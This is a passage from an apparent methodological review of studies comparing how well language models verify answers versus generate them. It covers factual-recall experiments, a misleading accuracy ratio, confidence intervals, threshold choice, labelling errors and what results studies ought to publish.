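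Base accuracy doesn't explain the small gain on Natural Questions, where Qwen-2 72B was 41% accurate and had far more room to improve than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, filtering with the same kind of verifier, which scores an answer by the probability of the word "Correct", raised the model's accuracy by 2.38 points from 82%. If each benchmark is treated as a single problem, filtering raised the odds of a correct answer by 18% on GSM8K and by about 1% on Natural Questions.

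But some of that difference could come from the spread of difficulty. Factual questions may resemble the mixed task in the table, because a model tends either to know a fact or not. The sampling settings would strengthen this tendency. Song and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, so a model that gave more than 90% to one word always chose it. Samples also have fewer chances to diverge in a short factual answer than in a maths solution, where they can diverge at every step. If all 128 answers to a question are the same, no verifier can improve on them. Pass@k would show how much a perfect verifier could have gained, but Song and colleagues report it for GSM8K and not for Natural Questions.

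Two details of the scoring may also have reduced the gains. First, a verifier gets no credit for approving a correct answer in an unlisted wording. Second, the filter may have kept the best four fifths of the answers rather than the best fifth, which would reduce the gains from even a good verifier. The quantile is unclear because one table labels it 0.8 and another labels the same numbers 0.2. Neither detail would explain why the gains with a fixed threshold are also close to zero.

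### Learning invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they could control how often each fact appeared in a model's training data, which is almost impossible with real facts. The facts covered six categories, including medicine, politics and religion, and they wrote ten differently worded sentences stating each one. They then trained eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on only these statements and no questions about them.

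After each pass through the training sentences, each model produced the answers and judged proposed ones. It judged each proposed answer twice, once when asked whether it was correct and once when asked whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to answer yes would not raise its score. The verification score is balanced accuracy.

Verification improved before generation in every model. The gap usually closed as both approached their maximum, and larger models reached that point faster. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its data, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

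The different chance levels can't explain this order. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on verification, but verification was sometimes well above that while generation was still near zero. A more serious worry is that the false statements may have been too easy to reject. In those that Davidson and colleagues describe in detail, the invented cure is paired with a real disease, as in "Hoibalbali" for malaria. A model could reject these and accept the true pairing merely because both names in the true pairing had appeared in its recent training. Pairing an invented disease with the invented cure for a different one would test whether the model had learned which cure goes with which disease.

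Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 50%, so some of this apparent resilience comes from the metric. But verification levelled off at a higher accuracy in larger models and after longer initial training, so the models had probably kept some knowledge of the facts.

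A third experiment replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both the new answer and the old one as correct. J would therefore be close to zero if the old answers served as the wrong answers, but it could still be high with unrelated wrong answers.

### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 learned, so they used facts that probably received different amounts of coverage. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. To make false versions, they changed the index value by up to 2%, the scores by up to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

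The sequence across topics and years was the same as in the training experiments. With little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they verified facts more accurately than they produced them, and with the most coverage, they did both accurately. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, while lottery numbers never fully reached it.

They also report averages over the three datasets. The table gives the results at low reasoning effort, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

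| Model | Generation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Difference (points) | J | J minus generation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 0.46 | +1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 0.25 | −5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −0.22 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 0.64 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 0.34 | −2 |

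GPT-5.4 nano had the largest raw gap, even though it verified worse than chance. It produced no correct answers, partly because it often refused to answer, but it never refused to verify. The raw gap widens as the models get smaller, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. But with J in place of balanced accuracy, the average gap nearly disappears for five of the six models and doesn't widen consistently.

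The averages combine facts at all three stages of learning, so they can hide a gap on some facts. GPT-5.4's J was 18 points above its generation accuracy on the 2013 basketball scores discussed earlier, but only one point above it on average. J must therefore be lower than generation accuracy on some other facts.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the basketball result with two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. GPT-5.4 is right half the time when asked for the score directly. If it judges each person's claim separately and its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right claim 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. The rest of the time, it accepts both or neither.

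### How both factual results can hold

The two studies appear to disagree about whether factual questions have a gap because they measured different things. A model that has only half learned a fact might give the right answer in 1% of its samples, but accept the right answer 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 85% and its J would be 0.7, both far above its generation accuracy. Filtering its own answers would raise accuracy only from 1% to 4.3%, because so few of them are correct. The filtering gain is therefore bound to be small at the stage where Davidson and colleagues find the clearest gap.

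The wrong answers also came from different sources. Song and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues made up wrong answers for the test. A model that has mistakenly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and probably approve it. It may still reject "Perth" and, if it has partly learned the correct fact, accept "Canberra". Its balanced accuracy would be good on a test that used Perth as the wrong answer, but it could not correct its own error.

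Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough during training to both state and verify them, so the gap had already closed. This explanation is incomplete, because Qwen-2 72B got 59% of the questions wrong and the smallest model got 93% wrong. A mixture of facts the models had learned well and facts they had never learned would fit better, since filtering helps with neither.

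The models and prompts also differed. Song and colleagues tested older base models that gave a one-word verdict, while Davidson and colleagues tested newer instruction-tuned models and told the open ones to reason first. Reasoning may matter less here than in maths, because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its generation accuracy at 45% and raised its J only from 0.46 to 0.51, but that comparison doesn't include a verifier with no reasoning.

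Song and colleagues have good evidence that their models could not improve their own answers to Natural Questions with this verifier, but that doesn't establish their broader conclusion that factual tasks have no significant gap. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether the gap they found helps a model choose among its own answers. They could test this with their eight open models by sampling many answers about each invented fact at every stage of training and filtering them. If the measures explain the disagreement, the filtering gain should stay near zero while only verification is improving, then rise briefly when correct answers begin to appear among the samples.

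### Nine tasks and a misleading ratio

Lu and colleagues made a wider comparison, across nine tasks. These included two maths sets (GSM8K and the AIME), Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The other four tested knowledge: CSQA on common sense, GPQA on graduate-level science, and the science and social science parts of MMLU. For each task, they averaged over the verifiers and plotted verification accuracy against solver accuracy, their term for base accuracy.

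They saw two clusters. GSM8K, the AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku had a higher ratio of verification accuracy to solver accuracy, and they describe these tasks as inherently easier to verify. The ratio is a poor basis for that claim, because it equals

t + (1 − f)(1 − p)/p

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the ratio is 3.2 when base accuracy is 20%, 1.4 at 50% and 0.95 at 80%. A harder task therefore has a higher ratio even if its answers are no easier to check. The ratio also depends on the answer format. For the model that knows 40% of the facts, it is 1.75 on open questions and 1.27 on questions with four options. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU were all published as multiple-choice tests, so their format alone would tend to put them in the lower group.

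Similar arithmetic undermines the finding that tasks which are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. A verifier that accepts every solution has an accuracy of exactly p, the fraction of solutions that are correct, so verification accuracy would correlate perfectly with solving accuracy without any checking. For any verifier whose true positive rate t and false positive rate f are constant across tasks, verification accuracy rises with p whenever t + f is more than 1, which is common because verifiers tend to be lenient.

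The filtering gain is better evidence because a very low base accuracy reduces it instead of inflating it. Lu and colleagues report that the same four tasks had higher gains in self-verification, within-family verification and cross-family verification. Every task used the same models, so different verifiers don't explain the difference. GSM8K is particularly informative because it is in the upper group on both the ratio and the gain, even though many of the models do well on it and high accuracy lowers both the ratio and the possible gain.

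This support is only partly independent of the ratio, however, for several reasons:

- The gains are pooled, so they include the benefit of leaving hard problems unanswered. The AIME set covers contests from 1983 to 2025, and each contest runs from fairly easy problems to very hard ones, which would raise the pooled gain.
- Multiple choice can lower the pooled gain, as in the example with four options, without making answers harder to check.
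- The gains also depend on base accuracy, which differs between tasks.
- Self-verification gained little on any task, so in that setting the grouping depends on small differences.

Memorization may also be a problem with the AIME. Lu and colleagues note that the AIME was an outlier and suggest that some models had been trained on similar problems. A verifier that has memorized an answer only has to compare it with the proposed one.

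They explain the grouping by how quickly a computer can check each kind of answer. As the puzzles grow, the time needed to solve Sudoku and 3SAT appears to grow exponentially, while checking remains fast. But the puzzles tested were too small to be hard in this sense. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT puzzles had at most eight variables and eight conditions. If each condition involves three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it seven times out of eight, so a single random guess would solve about 77% of puzzles with two conditions and 34% of those with eight.

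Matrix multiplication, which was not in the upper group, has the opposite problem. Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking a product, although Lu and colleagues say that none exists. It multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. For the four-by-four matrices in the test, though, it would save little, since it takes 48 multiplications instead of 64. We also can't infer much about what a language model will do from what a verifier can do in principle, as the Sudoku results of Song and colleagues showed.

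The explanation for the knowledge questions is more convincing, since judging an answer about social science requires much of the knowledge needed to give it. But GPQA and the science part of MMLU also include calculations, so they aren't direct replications of the Natural Questions result. The gains make it fairly likely that models check school-level maths better than multiple-choice knowledge questions, but they don't show how large the difference is or whether it would remain if both tasks had the same format.

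### Evidence that one task is easier to verify

A convincing comparison would use the same generators and verifiers on both tasks and sample many answers to each problem. It would then select problems of similar difficulty, such as those the generator solves between 40% and 60% of the time, and measure t and f on the generator's own answers. If t were 0.85 on both tasks, and f were 0.2 on maths and 0.5 on trivia, then at a base accuracy of 50% filtering would gain 31 points on maths and 13 on trivia. Neither base accuracy nor the spread of difficulty could explain that difference. The result would apply only to problems of middling difficulty, which may be rare in trivia.

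Both tasks should also use open questions, or both should offer the same number of options. The wrong answers are harder to match. A researcher who wants to predict how much filtering will help should use the generator's own mistakes. To find out whether one task is itself easier to check than the other, a researcher could use only the most common wrong answer to each problem, which would avoid comparing absurd answers on one task with tempting ones on the other. Using problems written after the models were trained would reduce the chance that a verifier has memorized the answers.

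Even this would not prove that a task is easier to verify than to solve. A verifier may solve each problem itself and compare answers, in which case it verifies maths better only because it solves maths better. The researcher can check for this by having the verifier attempt every problem first, then calculating J only on the problems it gets wrong. For the imaginary model that knows 40% of the facts, this J would be zero, because it can verify only what it knows. A model that can't complete a Sudoku grid but can reliably spot a repeated number in someone else's would have a J well above zero.

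## Estimation error and choices of protocol

Verification often adds only one to five percentage points to accuracy. Sampling error can easily exceed that gain, as can the effect of moving a threshold, mislabelling some answers or changing the rule for unreadable outputs.

### Error bars

In Jain's AIME study, GPT-5.4-mini selected a correct answer on 36 of 86 problems, or 41.9%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is

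proportion ± 1.96 × √(proportion × (1 − proportion) ÷ number of problems)

This gives ±10.4 points, so the model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar problems could plausibly be from 32% to 52%. The gain over picking at random was only about seven points.

The error in a difference can be smaller than the error in either accuracy. The selection shortfall was 12.8 points (54.7% minus 41.9%). Both accuracies come from the same 86 problems, and the selected answer can be correct only if the sample contains a correct answer. The difference is therefore 1 on the 11 problems where the sample contained a correct answer but the model didn't select it, and 0 on the other 75. This gives an interval of ±7.1 points, or about 6 to 20 points, which excludes zero. If the accuracies came from separate sets of 86 problems, the interval would be ±14.8 points, which includes zero.

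When two verifiers judge the same answers, only the problems where one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. Jain's stronger outside verifier had a three-problem advantage. Even if it fixed three choices and spoiled none, this would be weak evidence that it is better, because three disagreements between equally good verifiers would all favor the same one a quarter of the time.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems. If the gain from filtering has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, the average gain is uncertain by ±2.1 points with 86 problems and ±0.5 with the 1,320 questions in GSM8K. Differences of half a point on GSM8K are therefore not very reliable. Song and colleagues report the gain from Qwen-1.5 1.8B's yes-or-no verdicts as 1.58 points in their main table but 1.04 in a later table on combining filters.

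### Answers to the same problem

When a generator writes 64 answers to each of 100 problems, the 6,400 answers aren't independent evidence. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, further answers to a problem add no information after the first. The interval around the base accuracy of 50% is then ±9.8 points, but treating all the answers as independent would give ±1.2.

Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. With m answers per problem, the variance of the average is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

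1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same problem. With 64 answers and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is about 20 and the interval is ±5.5 points. Verdicts are correlated as well, since a verifier that gets a problem wrong may reject every correct answer to it.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole problems, a version of the method statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Draw problems at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the benchmark. Keep all the answers and verdicts for each one.
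2. Compute the measure on this new set. To compare two verifiers, compute it for both on the same set and subtract.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling works for precision, normalised gains and best-of-k accuracy without a separate formula for each. If a study averages over several datasets, it should resample within each one.

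The same problem arises with models, because the 144 generator–verifier pairs in the resampling test by Lu and colleagues came from only 12 models. One unusually lenient verifier would shift 12 of the points in their plot together. An interval for the correlation should therefore come from resampling models, and it would be much wider than one that treats the 144 points as independent.

### Ratios from a handful of answers

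Ratios computed for each problem need many answers per problem. Suppose a generator solves a problem 90% of the time, and the verifier has t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. The true headroom-normalised gain is 47%. If a researcher samples four answers, all four will be correct 66% of the time, which leaves no headroom to divide by. Over many such problems, the average ratio is 48% if the researcher excludes these cases and 17% if they count as zero. With 128 answers, the generator would almost never get them all right, so the choice would hardly matter.

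The ratios also vary widely. When three of the four answers are correct, the ratio is 100% if the verifier rejects the wrong answer and accepts at least one correct one, but −300% if it accepts only the wrong answer. Dividing by base accuracy is also unreliable on hard problems, because a small sample often contains no correct answers and the denominator is then zero. With few samples, it is safer to divide the average gain by the average headroom.

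### The V-STaR estimator

Best-of-k accuracy has its own source of noise if researchers estimate it by drawing k answers at random, selecting the top-scoring one and repeating. *V-STaR* avoids this by counting every possible set of k answers. Rank the N available answers by score, with the highest first. The answer at rank r wins in every set that contains it and no higher-ranked answer, so the other k − 1 answers must come from the N − r below it:

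best-of-k accuracy = sum over correct answers of C(N − r, k − 1) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The example in the paper's appendix has ten answers and k = 4, so there are 210 possible sets.

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Sets it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 84 |
| 2 | 0.7 | no | 56 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | 35 |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | 20 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | 10 |
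| 6 | 0.2 | yes | 4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | no | 1 |
| 8–10 | 0 | one of three | 0 |

Correct answers win 84 + 35 + 20 + 4 = 143 sets, so best-of-4 accuracy is 68.1%.

The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score, but in this example the answers at ranks 5 and 6 both score 0.2, and only one is correct. Swapping them raises the result to 71.0%, and breaking the tie at random gives 69.5%. The difference is small here, but ties matter much more for verifiers that give marks out of ten or accept-or-reject verdicts. If a verifier accepted all ten answers, best-of-4 accuracy should be 50%, the same as picking at random, but the formula would give 97.6% if the sorting program happened to list the correct answers first. Averaging over the possible orders of tied answers fixes this.

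*V-STaR* describes the estimator as having no variance, but this is true only of the choice of sets, and the error from having a limited number of answers and problems remains. The paper estimates best-of-64 accuracy from 128 answers per problem, so the top-ranked answer is selected in half of all the sets and the second in another quarter. The estimate for any one problem therefore depends on very few answers, and reducing the error relies on averaging over many problems. One of the paper's tests uses only 150 maths problems, which gives an accuracy of 50% a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points.

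### Choosing the threshold

A small change in threshold can reverse a result. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 0.5B judge its own GSM8K answers by the probability of "Correct". Keeping only answers that scored at least 0.7 raised accuracy by 3.81 points, from 26.2% to 30.0%. A threshold of 0.8 instead lowered accuracy by 6.59 points, from 26.2% to 19.6%.

The scores contain useful information, because keeping roughly the top fifth of answers to each problem gained 3.39 points. So either the few answers above 0.8 were unusually bad, or many problems had no answer above 0.8 and the calculation penalised them. The acceptance rate for each problem at each threshold would distinguish between these explanations.

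Trying several thresholds on the test data and reporting the best one biases the result upwards. Suppose five thresholds all have a true gain of zero, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the five will show a gain of about 1.2 points on average. In practice, the thresholds are evaluated on the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still favours the method with more settings to try.

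Song and colleagues report results at their best thresholds and say that these are the same for most models. Their GSM8K results only partly support this. The 0.7 quantile gave larger gains than their usual 0.8 for 20 of the 21 models, and a score threshold of 9 gave larger gains than 8 for 18 of them. These differences are usually under half a point, so choosing the best thresholds probably didn't inflate the reported gains by much. With a fixed probability threshold, there was no shared optimum, since 11 models did better at 0.7 and ten did better at 0.8.

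A cleaner procedure is to split the problems in half, choose the threshold on one half and measure the gain on the other, then swap the halves and average. All answers to the same problem have to go in the same half, because they are too alike to serve as separate data. Song and colleagues suggest finding the threshold with a small model and applying it to a large one, but they warn against expecting a threshold to transfer between tasks. Reusing the small model's threshold saves computation, but if both models answer the same test questions, the threshold is still partly fitted to those questions.

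### Errors in the labels

Most studies label an answer as correct if its final result matches the answer key, even if the reasoning is faulty. The verifier's instructions may also cover the reasoning. Lu and colleagues ask it whether the reasoning is sound, and Song and colleagues tell it to give full marks only if both the derivation and the answer are correct. Suppose 10% of the answers with a correct result have faulty reasoning, and the verifier rejects all of those but accepts 80% of the rest. Its measured t is 0.72 instead of 0.80, because the labels count its rejections of faulty reasoning as errors.

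Matching programs make mistakes too, often because they can't parse a correct answer in an unusual format. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked their labels, they looked only at answers that the first program had marked wrong or failed to parse. This is sensible if the first program is strict, but it misses any wrong answers that the program marked correct.

The next table shows two kinds of labelling error in the running example. In the middle column, the labels are wrong for 10% of the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones, regardless of whether the verifier accepted them. In the last column, a language model assigns the labels and makes some of the same mistakes as the verifier, so 40 of the incorrect answers that the verifier accepted are also labelled correct.

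| | True labels | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, labelled correct | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Rejected, labelled correct | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted, labelled wrong | 320 | 320 | 280 |
| Rejected, labelled wrong | 480 | 460 | 480 |
| Measured t | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Measured f | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Youden's J | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Filtering gain (points) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 17.7 |

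Unrelated errors make a verifier look worse than it is. In this example t suffers far more than f, because correct answers are scarce and 40 mislabelled ones make up 18% of the group. In general,

measured J = true J × (share of "correct" labels that are right + share of "wrong" labels that are right − 1)

Shared errors make a verifier look better. In the extreme case where the verifier itself supplies the labels, it scores perfectly.

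People can check a random sample of labels by hand to estimate the error rate. The sample should include all four combinations of label and verifier verdict. Rechecking only the answers where the verifier and the label disagree means that every correction raises the verifier's measured accuracy, and it misses the cases where both are wrong.

### Invalid outputs

A verifier sometimes runs out of space or omits its verdict. Zhou and colleagues count a missing verdict as half an acceptance, whereas Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack an answer in the required format. A third option is to count a missing verdict as a rejection. Suppose the verifier in the running example gives no verdict on a fifth of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones.

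| Rule for an invalid verdict | t | f | J | Filtering gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 13.3 |
| Count half an acceptance | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 10.6 |
| Count a rejection | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 13.3 |

Discarding answers that have no verdict gives the highest J but hides that the verifier often fails to give one. Counting them as rejections is closest to what a developer would do, since an answer without a verdict has not passed.

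Evaluators also need a rule for handling invalid answers from the generator. If 100 of the 800 wrong answers in the running example are unfinished, discarding them raises base accuracy from 20% to 22.2%. Discarding them may also make the benchmark easier, because models tend to reach the output limit on hard problems. Lu and colleagues publish the share of outputs they discarded for each model.

Counting unfinished answers as wrong creates a different problem, because a verifier can reject them without checking any maths. If it rejected those 100 answers and accepted half of the others at random, accuracy would rise by 2.2 points. Many of the GSM8K gains that Song and colleagues report are about this size. For verification with written reasoning, they prompted the model to mark down any solution without the required closing phrase, and they limited solutions to 512 tokens, so format checking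 could account for part of the gap. Measuring the gain on finished answers alone would show how much of it comes from format checking.

### How much computation the verifier gets

Repeating a verification helps if the verdict varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose the verifier has an 80% chance of accepting any given correct answer and a 40% chance of accepting any given wrong one, independently each time. A majority vote over five verdicts raises t from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers f from 0.4 to 0.32. In the running example, this increases the filtering gain from 13.3 to 22.6 points. But if the verifier always accepted the same 80% of correct answers and the same 40% of wrong ones, t and f would also be 0.8 and 0.4 for a single verdict, and voting would not change them.

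Song and colleagues used one verdict per answer to save computation, but they ran a small test with 64 verdicts on each of eight answers per question. For the larger Qwen-1.5 models, the 64 verdicts on the same answer usually hardly varied. Collecting more than one verdict per answer would therefore make little difference for those models on GSM8K, though it might help smaller ones.

Longer reasoning can change a verifier's verdicts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it helped the two Qwen3 verifiers detect errors, mainly on easier problems. Song and colleagues limited written justifications to 50 words, which leaves little room to rework a calculation. A small gap measured under that limit is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do with more space.

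A study should state the number and length of the verdicts each answer received, and compare methods that use equal compute. If a verdict takes as much compute as an answer, writing ten answers and checking each five times uses the compute of 60 answers. The same compute would be enough for 30 answers with one check each, or 60 answers and a majority vote.

### What to publish

For each problem, a study should publish at least:

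- the number of correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected
- the number of invalid outputs, separately for the generator and the verifier
- the raw score and label of every answer, if the verifier gives scores

It should also state how the researchers chose the threshold, where the labels came from, how often a manual check found them wrong, and how much computation each verdict used.

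Readers can use the four counts to recompute base accuracy, t, f, J, precision and every version of the filtering gain, pooled or per problem. They can also compute pass@k up to the number of answers sampled, and resample the problems to get confidence intervals. If the verifier judged only a selection of the answers, the study must also report the number of correct answers in the full sample. For example, the balanced sets of eight answers that Zhou and colleagues used would alone give the wrong base accuracy.

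Readers can't compute AUROC or best-of-k accuracy from the counts alone, because both depend on the order of the scores. Raw scores also let readers try other thresholds and ways of breaking ties. For GSM8K, the counts would fit in a file of about 1,300 rows for each model and verification method.
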